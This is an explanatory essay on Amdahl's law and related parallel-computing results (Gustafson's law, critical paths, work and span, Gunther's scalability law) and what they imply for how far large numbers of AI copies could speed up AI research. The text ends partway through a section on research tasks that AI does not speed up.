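# Amdahl's law and the limits of parallel AI labor

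## Parallel AI workers and steps that must wait their turn

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about how much sooner a job can finish when more processors share it. Most jobs contain steps that can't be divided among processors, and the whole job can never take less time than those steps, however many processors work on the rest. The computer architect Gene Amdahl had computers in mind, but the reasoning holds for workers of any kind. The law is therefore relevant to a current debate among people who study AI about how fast AI research, or the building of factories and power plants, could go if millions of AI systems did the work.

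### Copying a trained model

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Producing the file takes weeks or months of computation, but a company that has it can load it onto as many machines as it owns and give each copy different work. These parallel copies are instances of the same system working at the same time. Human organizations can't copy a trained employee this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a company would have to teach only one automated researcher and could then make replicas.

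Computing power, or compute, limits the number of copies. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained the model can then run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that they could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model of that time, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years.

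Other estimates start from tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. In October 2025 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Converting that into a number of workers requires a guess at how many tokens equal a human working day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces roughly 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks of known length, the model GPT-5 used the equivalent of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per human working day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The count covers only tasks the models could already do.

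Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, made a similar calculation for AI researchers. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day to get 20 million researchers, and allowed a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end of that range would multiply the workforce hundreds of times. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may be wrong. Forethought considered that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people, at least until running costs fell.

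Groups of AI agents, systems that can run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, already do some research. According to *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), an essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In a smaller project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running its Claude models studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the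 result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The agents' work on that project totaled 800 hours. One agent running day and night would need about 33 days to do it, and ten would need a little over three if none of them ever had to wait for another.

### What the researchers would be doing

Whether parallel AI workers have to wait depends on the work. Anthropic divides the work of making a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US database of occupations, is much more detailed, listing more than sixty tasks in six categories. In one group of tasks, someone monitors a training run, catches problems as they emerge and brings the run back on course.

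A typical piece of research begins with an idea, such as a change to how a model learns from its data. Someone writes the code, and then an experiment tests the change, often by comparing a small model trained with it to one trained without it. Someone analyzes the results, and other people check them. If the change seems to help, it may go into a full training run, the long computation that produces the company's next model.

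Much of this work can be done in parallel. A hundred researchers can try a hundred ideas, and several can split the coding for one of them. But nobody can analyze an experiment before it has run, and often nobody knows which experiment to run next until the last one's results are in. Even Aschenbrenner, who expected very fast progress, raised the possibility in *Situational Awareness* that millions of automated researchers would be left waiting for their jobs to finish.

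### The software intelligence explosion

Running many copies of an AI matters most to forecasters when the copies work on improving AI. Better AI systems do more and better research, which produces still better systems. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating in this way through better algorithms alone, with hardware and human labor held fixed. "Software" here includes everything apart from the chips: the model's design, the training method, the data, and the programs that let the model use tools. Chan and colleagues look at software by itself because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better or more numerous chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

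The loop may not accelerate, because improvements also get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite, though in reality physical limits would intervene. If instead each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

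Both versions assume that two researchers write papers twice as fast as one. If the explosive version required each paper to be finished before the next could begin, with each still taking a month, extra researchers would have nothing to do. Successive doublings need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, so they would take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, the same timetable as the fizzle. Real research is nowhere near that sequential, but it isn't perfectly divisible either, and the forecast depends a good deal on where it lies between the two.

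### Finishing sooner and finishing more

"Ten times faster" can refer to latency, the time it takes to finish one job, or to throughput, the number of jobs finished in a given period. A laboratory whose one team needs three months for a project can add nine similar teams and complete ten projects every three months. Its throughput rises tenfold, but each project still takes three months. Speedup, the usual measure of what extra workers achieve, can refer to an improvement in either latency or throughput.

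For independent projects, throughput may be all that matters, but in a feedback loop each round needs something from the round before. Ten teams starting today from the same model can explore more ways to improve it, and one of them may find a bigger improvement than a single team would have, but none of them can start from the improved model until it exists.

The economist Philip Trammell makes a related point about research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as much of everything, but two research teams may make the same discovery, which is worth little more than making it once. Extra researchers help only to the extent that the work can be split into different useful tasks, done at the same time, and recombined. His example is a robot factory that wants to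 raise its productivity. However many engineers rush in, productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably several times over. He thinks AI experiments are limited in the same way. More compute lets a laboratory run more streams of experiments at once, but shortening each stream takes something else, such as faster chips.

The critical path, as project planners call it, sets this minimum time. It is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, and no number of workers can finish the job sooner than that chain allows. Suppose a team is testing a new training method. Writing the code takes two days, running the experiment takes five, and analyzing it takes one. The analysis also needs a set of test questions, which a colleague can write in three days while the other work goes on. Assume that each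 step already has as many people as can usefully share it. The chain through the code and the experiment takes eight days and the chain through the questions takes four, so the first is the critical path. Writing the questions in one day instead of three would not shorten the project, but saving a day on the code would shorten it by a day.

A critical path can still get shorter if its steps go faster or someone finds a way to do without one of them. If the code and the experiment together took less than three days, everyone would be waiting for the test questions instead. The critical path limits how much adding workers can speed up a project, but it doesn't limit these other ways of speeding it up.

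### Three obstacles under one name

In computing, the serial fraction is the share of a job's original running time spent on steps that can't be divided among workers. People who apply the idea to a research laboratory often use the phrase for anything that would hold up a large AI workforce. This broader use covers three obstacles with different remedies.

Some work is hard to divide because each step depends on the result of the last, as when a researcher works through a long proof or traces a fault in a program from one clue to the next. A second researcher can check the work or try another route, but cannot start a step before the previous one is finished. A faster thinker would complete the whole chain sooner.

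Other tasks may be easy to divide among workers but still take as long as before because AI does not speed them up. If a company requires a person to read every change to its code, ten people can read ten changes at once, and the delay comes from having too few readers. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The unaccelerated share is the share of the original time spent on tasks that AI does not speed up, whether or not they can be divided. It shrinks when AI can do more of the work, when the company hires more people, or when it decides to review less.

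Some processes also take a fixed amount of time in the world. An experiment may occupy a cluster of chips for a week, and full training runs can take three months or more. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes a project with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research to analyze data from millions of brain cells. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) gives the number of agents as 1,946. This kind of analysis is easy to divide among agents, but the resulting leads still need laboratory tests, and adding another two thousand agents does not make a test in living cells run faster. Faster thinking does not speed up the test either, although it may help researchers choose fewer or shorter tests.

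These obstacles can overlap. A training run takes a long time partly because it makes many small adjustments to the model, each starting from the result of the one before. Researchers may see the run as a process of fixed length, while engineers see it as a sequential computation. It still helps to distinguish the obstacles. Chan and colleagues treat research that is hard for people to do in parallel, tasks that are hard to automate, and time-intensive processes as separate frictions. They find only indirect evidence on how much hard-to-automate tasks would slow an intelligence explosion, and no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes would.

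Suppose a project takes a single researcher 100 days. Seventy of those days go to work that any number of AI copies could divide without loss, such as reading papers, writing code and analyzing data. For another 20 days the researcher waits for experiments to run, and extra copies do not shorten the wait. The last 10 days go to human review, which takes the same time as long as the same people do it in the same way. The three parts do not overlap. In real projects, however, copies repeat each other's work, people write the next piece of code while an experiment is still running, and a company may hand part of the review to an AI system.

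## Amdahl's law and its assumptions

### The 1967 debate

In the 1960s, computer designers disagreed about how to build the fastest machines. Some wanted to keep improving the single processor, which carried out one instruction after another. Others thought that approach was nearing its limits and wanted to connect many processors. They debated the question at a conference in Atlantic City in April 1967, and that December the magazine Computer Design (1967) printed four papers from the debate, each arguing for a different kind of machine. Gene Amdahl, who worked at IBM, defended the single processor. Daniel Slotnick argued for arrays such as his proposed ILLIAC IV, in which one control unit would direct many arithmetic units at once.

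Amdahl's *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) drew on records of the instructions computers executed. About 40% were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve it, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

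If housekeeping takes 40% of a job's original running time, halving it leaves 20%, so the job can run at most five times faster. Cutting housekeeping to a third leaves about 13%, which raises the limit to 7.5 times. Amdahl advised designers that effort spent on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

The printed paper contains no formula. John Gustafson, a computer scientist who knew Amdahl, recalled in HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015) that the slides for the talk included one, as a standard piece of engineering arithmetic. Three years after the talk, Willis Ware printed it in a report for the RAND Corporation and called it "Amdahl's law". In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl also remembered working out a formula for the debate, but he never called it a law and did not hear the name for several years.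 Los Alamos Science's *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* still credited the model to Ware in 1983.

Amdahl came to think that people had applied his argument too broadly. He had meant it for a machine with one control unit, and he later supported machines whose processors each followed their own instructions. Copies of an AI system are more like those machines than like the ILLIAC IV, and his 40% figure is not evidence of how much of their work is sequential. The formula still applies to them, because it is only arithmetic about a job that workers can partly share.

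### From the serial fraction to the limit

Suppose one worker needs a time T to do a job, and let s be the serial fraction. The steps that nobody can divide take sT, and everything else takes (1 − s)T. With N workers, the indivisible steps still take sT. The rest, split into N equal pieces that the workers do at the same time, takes (1 − s)T/N. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

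speedup = T / (sT + (1 − s)T/N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

T cancels, so the speedup depends only on the serial fraction s and the number of workers N. As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. A job with a serial fraction of 5% can therefore run at most 20 times faster.

| Workers (N) | Speedup when s = 5% | Time for a job that took 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 days |
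| 10 | 6.9 | 14.5 days |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.0 days |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.1 days |
| No limit on workers | 20 | 5 days |

The first nine extra workers save more than 85 days, while the last 900 in the table save less than one day. With 1,000 workers, the indivisible steps take up almost all of the job's duration, so most of the workers are idle for most of it.

The 100-day research project described earlier has a much lower limit. AI copies can divide 70 days of its work, but they can't shorten the 20 days of experiments or the 10 days of human review. Ten copies finish in 30 + 7 = 37 days, a speedup of 2.7. A hundred copies finish in 30.7 days, a speedup of 3.26. The limit is 100/30, or about 3.33. Going from a hundred copies to a million would save about 17 hours.

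Shortening the other 30 days has a larger effect. If the company hired enough reviewers to do the review in five days, ten copies would finish in 32 days, and the limit on the speedup would rise to four. The formula gives the maximum speedup from extra copies when the rest of the project stays the same.

### Speeding up one part of a process

The same algebra works when the cause of the improvement is something other than extra workers. The computer scientists Mark Hill and Michael Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2008), gave what they called the modern version of the law. If a fraction f of a process becomes S times faster, the remaining 1 − f takes as long as before and the improved part takes f/S of the original time, so

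overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function took no time, the whole program would run only four times faster.

In Amdahl's case, f is the share of the job that can be divided among workers, and S is the number of workers. But S can also be the speedup from a better tool, a faster chip or an AI system that writes code faster than a person. The limit on the overall speedup then depends on 1 − f, the share of the job that isn't sped up.

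Suppose that 40 of the 70 divisible days in the 100-day project go to writing code, and that one researcher gets an AI tool that makes coding ten times faster but helps with nothing else. The project now takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, a speedup of 1.6, and no coding tool could raise the speedup above 1.67. The tool leaves 60% of the original work unaccelerated, but AI copies could divide half of that, the reading and data analysis. If someone measured the tool's effect and assumed that copies couldn't shorten any of the 60%, they would put the limit for a large AI workforce at 1.67 instead of 3.33.

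When parts of a project speed up by different factors, the new total time is the sum of each part's old time divided by its own factor. Suppose a project takes 70 days of work that AI can do, 10 days of review and 20 days of other work. Ten AI copies cut the 70 days to 7, and twice as many reviewers cut the 10 days to 5, so the total falls from 100 days to 32. This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but they might well do more of the tasks that have become faster.

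### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that the size of the job is fixed. This assumption fits when someone wants a particular result sooner, but it understates the value of extra workers to someone who would use them to do a bigger job in the same time.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the work splits evenly among any number of workers, which makes the predicted speedup too optimistic. If the work consists of 17 equal pieces, 16 workers need two rounds to finish it, so that part of the job goes 8.5 times faster rather than 16. Amdahl acknowledged that his formula overstated the ILLIAC IV's performance in this way. He expected the irregular shapes and uneven materials of real physical problems to reduce the performance of parallel machines by a factor of roughly three to ten. Similarly, a laboratory with only three ideas worth testing can't split the work evenly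 among a hundred teams.

The formula also leaves out coordination overhead, which again makes it optimistic. In his 1967 paper, Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would do only 1.8 times the work of one, because they would sometimes have to wait for each other, and that they would need 2.2 times the hardware. In *Compilers and More*, an article on whether the law was still relevant, Michael Wolfe (2015) points to the time that parallel programs spend starting tasks, passing messages and synchronizing them, overhead that a processor working alone avoids.

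Finally, the derivation assumes that many workers use the same method as one, so it can overestimate or underestimate the speedup. Parallel methods often need extra steps, but they sometimes need fewer. Wolfe's example is a search through a telephone book for a particular number, with one person starting at the front and another in the middle. On average, they finish about twice as fast as one person. But if the number is the first entry in the second half, the second person finds it immediately, while a lone searcher would have to read half the book first. A group of researchers trying several approaches at once can get lucky in the same way.

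A new method can also remove serial steps. Wolfe thinks Amdahl's estimate of the sequential share was much too high, because programmers later learned to write programs that hardly needed to run in sequence. A serial fraction measured for one method may therefore be wrong for another, and a company with a million AI workers would have good reason to look for one with fewer serial steps. For example, it might run ten versions of an experiment at once instead of waiting for each result before choosing the next version. Even if nine turned out to be useless, the company would have saved several rounds of waiting.

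Wolfe concluded that the law should be retired, but that goes further than his examples justify. Each way he describes of getting around the limit changes the job, the method or the machines. The limit still holds for a given job done in a given way by a given kind of worker, and the actual speedup is usually well below it because the pieces of work are uneven and coordination takes time. The law is a poor guide to what happens when people reorganize the work.

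### Work and span

Dividing a job into a serial part and a parallel part is crude, because most projects have many steps that depend on one another in complicated ways. Computer scientists represent such a job as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any that must wait for it. In *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, Charles Leiserson explains how to find the greatest possible speedup from two measurements of the graph, called work and span. Work is the total time one worker would take to do all the steps, and span is the length of the critical path.

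The work and the span each set a minimum time. N workers can't finish sooner than the work divided by N, since each does one step at a time, and no number of workers can finish sooner than the span. The greatest possible speedup is therefore the work divided by the span, a ratio that Leiserson calls the parallelism of the job. His example has 18 steps of equal length, nine of them in the longest chain, so its parallelism is only two, even though the drawing looks as if it could keep several processors busy.

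The test of a new training method in the previous section had a critical path of eight days, and writing the test questions took another three. One team would need 11 days to do all the work, and two teams would need eight. The parallelism is 11/8, or about 1.4, so a third team would have nothing to do.

Amdahl's law is a special case of this account. If some steps can only happen one after another with nothing else going on, they lie on the critical path, and the span is at least their combined length. The graph also covers cases that Amdahl's simpler formula handles badly, such as when one team writes the test questions while another writes the code.

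In the MIT lecture *Scheduling Theory and Task-Parallel Algorithms I*, Leiserson (2022) proved that a schedule comes close to these minimum times if it never leaves a worker idle while a step is ready to start. Suppose that every step takes one hour. In some hours, enough steps are ready to occupy all N workers, and there can be at most work/N such hours before the work runs out. In every other hour, the workers carry out all the ready steps, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one, so there can be at most as many of these hours as the span. The total time is therefore at most work/N plus the span, which is no more than twice the best possible time.

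If the parallelism is ten times the number of workers, the span adds at most 10% to the time that perfect division would take. Leiserson recommends aiming for about that much parallelism. If there are ten times as many workers as the parallelism, at least nine-tenths of their time is wasted.

Someone has to know the graph to do the calculation. A programmer can measure a program's work and span by running it. In research, the steps that follow an experiment often depend on its result, so a manager may be able to draw the graph only after the project is over. That graph also reflects the team's choices, including any steps they did in sequence out of habit.

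### When extra workers slow a job down

In Amdahl's formula, an extra worker never slows the work down. In practice, new people on a project ask questions, need to learn what the others have done, and may change something a colleague relies on. Los Alamos Science added a term for this kind of overhead and pointed out that if the overhead keeps growing with the number of processors, the speedup reaches a maximum and then falls.

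The performance analyst Neil Gunther proposed a specific form for the overhead in 1993, which he now calls the universal scalability law. In the notation used here, the version that Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyzed is

speedup = N / (1 + s(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Without the last term, this equation is a rearranged form of Amdahl's law. The last term represents the time spent keeping workers' information consistent, and κ (kappa) sets its size. N(N − 1) is proportional to the number of pairs of workers, so doubling a large workforce roughly quadruples this term. The speedup is greatest when N is the square root of (1 − s)/κ.

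With a serial fraction of 5% again and a κ of only 0.0001, the speedup peaks at 14.4 with about 97 workers. Ten workers achieve a speedup of 6.9, almost the same as under Amdahl's law. A thousand achieve only 6.6, so they finish later than the ten. With 9,500 workers the job takes as long as it would with one, and with more than 9,500 it takes longer.

Gunther compares this to Brooks's law, a saying among software managers that adding people to a late project makes it later. The comparison is an analogy, since his law comes from computer systems research, where analysts fit s and κ to measured performance. His law also adds time for every pair of workers, as if each had to keep up with all the others. Companies divide people into teams partly to avoid this, and AI copies might share information more easily than people do. The example shows that coordination time too small to notice in a trial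 with ten copies could determine the outcome with a thousand. It is not a prediction that a thousand AI researchers would do worse than ten.

Gunther also derives Amdahl's law from a model of a queue, which gives the serial fraction another meaning. Suppose a researcher works alone for 19 hours on each project and then needs one hour with the company's only reviewer. Review takes one hour of every 20, so s is 5%. The reviewer can approve only one project an hour, so the company's output can't exceed 20 times that of one researcher, however many it hires. If ten researchers all finish together and queue for review, their output is 6.9 times that of one, as in Amdahl's formula. If they finish at least an hour apart, nobody has to wait and their output is ten times that of one. Scheduling can therefore bring the company closer to the limit of 20, but raising the limit requires a second reviewer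 or a faster one.

### Estimating a serial fraction from results

Amdahl's formula predicts a speedup from a serial fraction, but often the speedup is the easier of the two to observe. Alan Karp and Horace Flatt proposed working backward in *Measuring parallel processor performance* (1990), which they illustrated with results from a standard computing benchmark and from prize-winning parallel programs. If N workers finish a job ψ (psi) times sooner than one, then 1/ψ = s + (1 − s)/N. Solving for s gives the Karp–Flatt measure:

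s = (1/ψ − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Suppose one AI agent takes 50 hours to do a job and ten agents take 10 hours, a speedup of five. The formula gives (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.111, so the job behaves as if 11% of it were serial. If that figure stayed the same, 20 agents would achieve a speedup of 6.4, and no number of agents could achieve more than nine.

Now suppose someone tries 20 agents and finds a speedup of only 5.5. The measure gives (0.182 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 14%. A true serial fraction would not rise as agents were added, so something else must be growing with their number, such as the time spent coordinating or the unevenness of the pieces. Under Gunther's law, the measure equals s + κN. In the example with a serial fraction of 5%, the measure would be 5.1% with ten workers, 6% with 100 and 15% with 1,000.

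The ten agents may have reached only half of the ideal speedup because they waited for an experiment, repeated each other's work or had too little to do. A single measurement can't separate these causes, because the formula attributes every shortfall to serial work. The measure also requires the time one worker would take on the same job. It is easy to rerun a computer program on a single processor to find this, but a laboratory rarely repeats a finished research project with one researcher.

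## Gustafson's reply: larger problems in the same time

Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, but people who get a more powerful computer often give it more to do. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that it was more realistic to assume a fixed running time than a fixed problem size. When scientists choose how finely a simulation divides up space, for example, they usually pick a level of detail that lets it finish in the time they are willing to wait. Sun and Lu (2023), in *The Memory-Bounded Speedup Model and Its Impacts in Computing*, give the example of weather forecasters, who may use a faster machine to add detail to the simulation and publish a more accurate forecast at the usual time, rather than publish the forecast earlier.

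### The Sandia experiments

In the mid-1980s Alan Karp offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run 200 times faster on a parallel computer than on a single processor. Under Amdahl's law, that requires a serial fraction of no more than half a percent. Gustafson and two colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories won the money with a machine that had 1,024 processors, each with half a megabyte of memory. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) describes the three programs they used, which simulated a wave hitting a barrier, an unstable flow of gas, and a beam bending under a load.

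They first ran problems small enough to fit on one processor. The wave simulation took a single processor about three and a half hours and the whole machine 20 seconds, a speedup of 637. Then they gave each processor a region as large as the entire original problem, so the grid had 1,024 times as many points. The whole machine took 12,824 seconds for this larger simulation, almost the same as the 12,780 seconds one processor had needed for the small one.

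| Program | Speedup on the small problem | Serial share of one processor's time | Speedup on the large problem | Serial share of the parallel run | Serial share of one processor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 637 | 0.06% | 1,020 | 0.34% | 0.0003% |
| Gas flow | 519 | 0.1% | 1,009 | 1.3% | 0.001% |
| Beam | 502 | 0.1% | 1,019 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

The large problems could not fit in one processor's memory, so the team estimated how long a single processor with enough memory would have taken. The estimates were five months for the wave, 3.6 years for the gas and about 20 years for the beam.

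The serial shares in the table include every kind of lost time. If the processors had divided the small wave problem perfectly, they would have finished in 12.5 seconds instead of 20. Of the extra 7.5 seconds, 4.2 came from each processor running less efficiently on a very small piece of the problem, and 2.6 from communication. Only 0.7 seconds went to loading the program and to input and output that could not overlap with the calculation.

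### Two laws or one

Gustafson credited the formula for the speedup on a larger problem to his colleague Edwin Barsis. Suppose N workers finish a job in time T, and let s′ be the share of that time spent on steps that they can't divide. A single worker would need s′T for those steps and N(1 − s′)T for everything else. The scaled speedup is the single worker's time divided by the time the N workers took:

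scaled speedup = (s′T + N(1 − s′)T) / T = N + (1 − N)s′

With 1,000 workers and an s′ of 5%, the scaled speedup is about 950. Amdahl's formula gives only 19.6 for 1,000 workers and a serial fraction of 5%. Newspaper articles about the Sandia results suggested that the team had disproved Amdahl's law.

The two formulas disagree here only because the two figures of 5% are shares of different totals. Suppose the 1,000 workers spend 100 days on a job, five of them on serial steps and 95 on work that they divide. One worker would need 5 + 95,000 days, or about 260 years, and the serial steps would take up only 0.005% of that time. With this much smaller serial fraction, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950. In general,

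s = s′ / (s′ + N(1 − s′))

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, found that Gustafson had himself confused the two fractions. Gustafson's article gives serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8% for the Sandia programs, for which Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of only about 110 to 200. But these were shares of the parallel run. After converting them, Shi got speedups of 1,016 to 1,020 from Amdahl's formula, in line with the measurements. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, had already noted that both kinds of speedup follow from Amdahl's law under different assumptions about problem size.

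*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) expresses Gustafson's law in Amdahl's form by letting the divisible share of the job grow with the number of workers. If that share is 95% for one worker, it is 99.5% for ten and 99.995% for 1,000. The scaled speedup keeps rising only because the job keeps growing. If a million workers shared the 260-year job, they would need just over five days and spend 98% of that time on the serial steps.

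Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, proposed a third rule, in which the problem grows until it fills the computer's memory. Their formula reduces to Amdahl's if the work stays the same, and to Gustafson's if the work grows in proportion to the number of processors. The work often grows faster than that. Sixteen times as much memory can hold square tables of numbers four times as wide, and multiplying two such tables takes 64 times as much work. If 10% of the original job is serial, Sun and Ni's rule gives 16 processors a speedup of 15.6, compared with 14.5 under Gustafson's law and 6.4 under Amdahl's. But the larger job also takes the longest of the three, running 3.7 times as long on 16 processors as the original did on one.

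### Larger problems can take longer

The Sandia wave simulation had a similar limitation. It advanced in small steps of simulated time, each calculated from the one before, and a finer grid needed shorter steps. The team used the same number of steps for both problems, so the large run, with a grid 32 times finer in each direction, covered only 1/32 as much simulated time. Covering the same simulated time as the small run would have taken 32 times as many steps and almost five days. To finish in the original three and a half hours, the team could have made the grid only about ten times finer in each direction.

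The beam calculation also needed more rounds to finish as the grid became finer. The largest version would have taken more than a week on all 1,024 processors, so the team measured the time per 100 rounds instead of running it to the end. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, *Limits on parallelism in the numerical solution of linear PDEs*, found the same difficulty in a broad class of physical simulations. It derived a minimum time for calculating the solution at a single point, regardless of the number of processors. This minimum rises as the permitted error falls.

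In these cases the larger problem has a longer critical path. The same could happen in research if a laboratory with a million AI workers took on more ambitious projects that required more experiments in sequence.

Gustafson also assumed that the serial steps take no longer when the job gets bigger. This may be true of loading a program, but it probably isn't true of reading research results. Suppose a job takes one worker 100 days, including five to read the results and decide what to do next, which only one person can do. A job 1,000 times larger produces 1,000 times as many results, so this part takes that person 5,000 days. A thousand workers can still do everything else in 95 days. One worker would need 100,000 days for the whole job, so the speedup is 19.6, the same as Amdahl's formula gives for a serial fraction of 5%. When the serial steps grow in proportion to the job, enlarging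 the job doesn't raise the limit.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) makes this kind of assumption in a model of work with AI agents. In the model, a constant share of the decisions in any task is too unfamiliar for the agents, so a person has to make them. People also have to check the agents' work. A task twice as large therefore takes about twice as much human effort. Liang concludes that agents let people solve more routine problems in the same time but don't speed up exploration of new ones. This may describe research that people direct closely. The model excludes AI systems that set their own goals, so it has little bearing on a laboratory where AI also makes the unfamiliar decisions.

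Sometimes a better method slows the growth of the serial steps. Loading a program onto 512 of the Sandia processors one at a time took 61 seconds. When each processor that had the program passed it on to others, loading took 1.3 seconds. Similarly, pairs of processors exchanged partial totals to combine their results, so 1,024 processors needed only ten rounds. AI researchers could merge their findings in pairs too, although a summary of two research reports, unlike the sum of two numbers, can leave out something important.

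### Research goals that grow and goals that stay fixed

Some research goals can grow with the workforce. A laboratory with more AI researchers can test more hypotheses, try more variants of a training method or search for faults in more programs. Other goals are single results that people want as soon as possible, such as the next model, a proof of a particular conjecture or a vaccine for a new disease. Extra workers help with these only if they can divide the work or make an early success more likely.

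*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that involved both kinds of goal. Sixteen AI agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can execute. At first the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could pick a different one to fix. Later the agents tried to compile Linux, a large operating system, which amounted to a single task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

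Carlini found a way to divide the task. He compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with an established compiler and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler, so different agents could look for different faults at the same time. This method made much more of the work divisible without changing the goal. Some faults still appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding those took further work.

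*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams of language models on fixed amounts of work, with the tasks assigned in advance. Without a change of method like Carlini's, the gains stayed within Amdahl's bound and were largest for tasks made up of independent parts.

Trying many things at once can also produce a success sooner when most attempts fail. Suppose a vaccine trial takes a year and each candidate has a one in four chance of passing. Testing candidates one after another would take four years on average to find one that passes. Testing eight at once would give a 90% chance of having a vaccine after one year. Testing a thousand at once would make success almost certain, but the trial would still take a year.

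Beyond some point, testing more ideas may add very little value. If each idea independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, testing 100 ideas gives a 63% chance of at least one solution, and testing 1,000 makes a solution nearly certain. Testing 10,000 instead of 1,000 is ten times as much work, all of which counts toward scaled speedup, but someone who needs only one solution gains almost nothing. If each success is instead a separate improvement, 10,000 ideas would yield about 100 improvements rather than ten, and the extra tests might be very valuable if a laboratory could combine them all in its next model.

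### How much each round can achieve

Gustafson's argument is useful to people who expect a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far beyond them. Suppose each new model takes at least a month to train and test, however many AI researchers work on it. That allows at most 12 rounds a year. If each round makes the software 10% more efficient, efficiency roughly triples over the year. If each round doubles it, the gain is a factor of 4,096. So a minimum time for each round doesn't by itself rule out very fast progress. The pace also depends on how much each round achieves, and a larger workforce can do more in the same month.

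But the argument doesn't show that a thousand times as much research would raise the gain per round from 10% to 100%, or even to 20%. The Sandia team measured how much calculation its processors did, and Denning pointed out that even in computing, the amount of calculation differs from the size of the problem solved. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, four times as many processors can handle a problem only twice as large. The corresponding question for AI research is how much better the next model gets when more researchers work on it. The argument also doesn't show how to fit a thirteenth round into the year, which would require a shorter critical path.

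The Sandia comparison also depends on other resources growing with the workforce. Each additional processor came with its own memory, so it could take on another region of the simulation. An additional AI researcher may need chips to run experiments, and in a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays fixed. More copies could then propose more hypotheses, but the laboratory could test more of them each month only if each experiment used less computing power or the laboratory diverted computing power from other work.

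## Research tasks that AI does not speed up

People who apply Amdahl's law to AI research usually focus on work that AI can't do, or can't do faster than people. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of statistics. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If such decisions take up 10% of a project's time and AI can't make them, AI can speed up the project at most tenfold.

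The argument has four premises:

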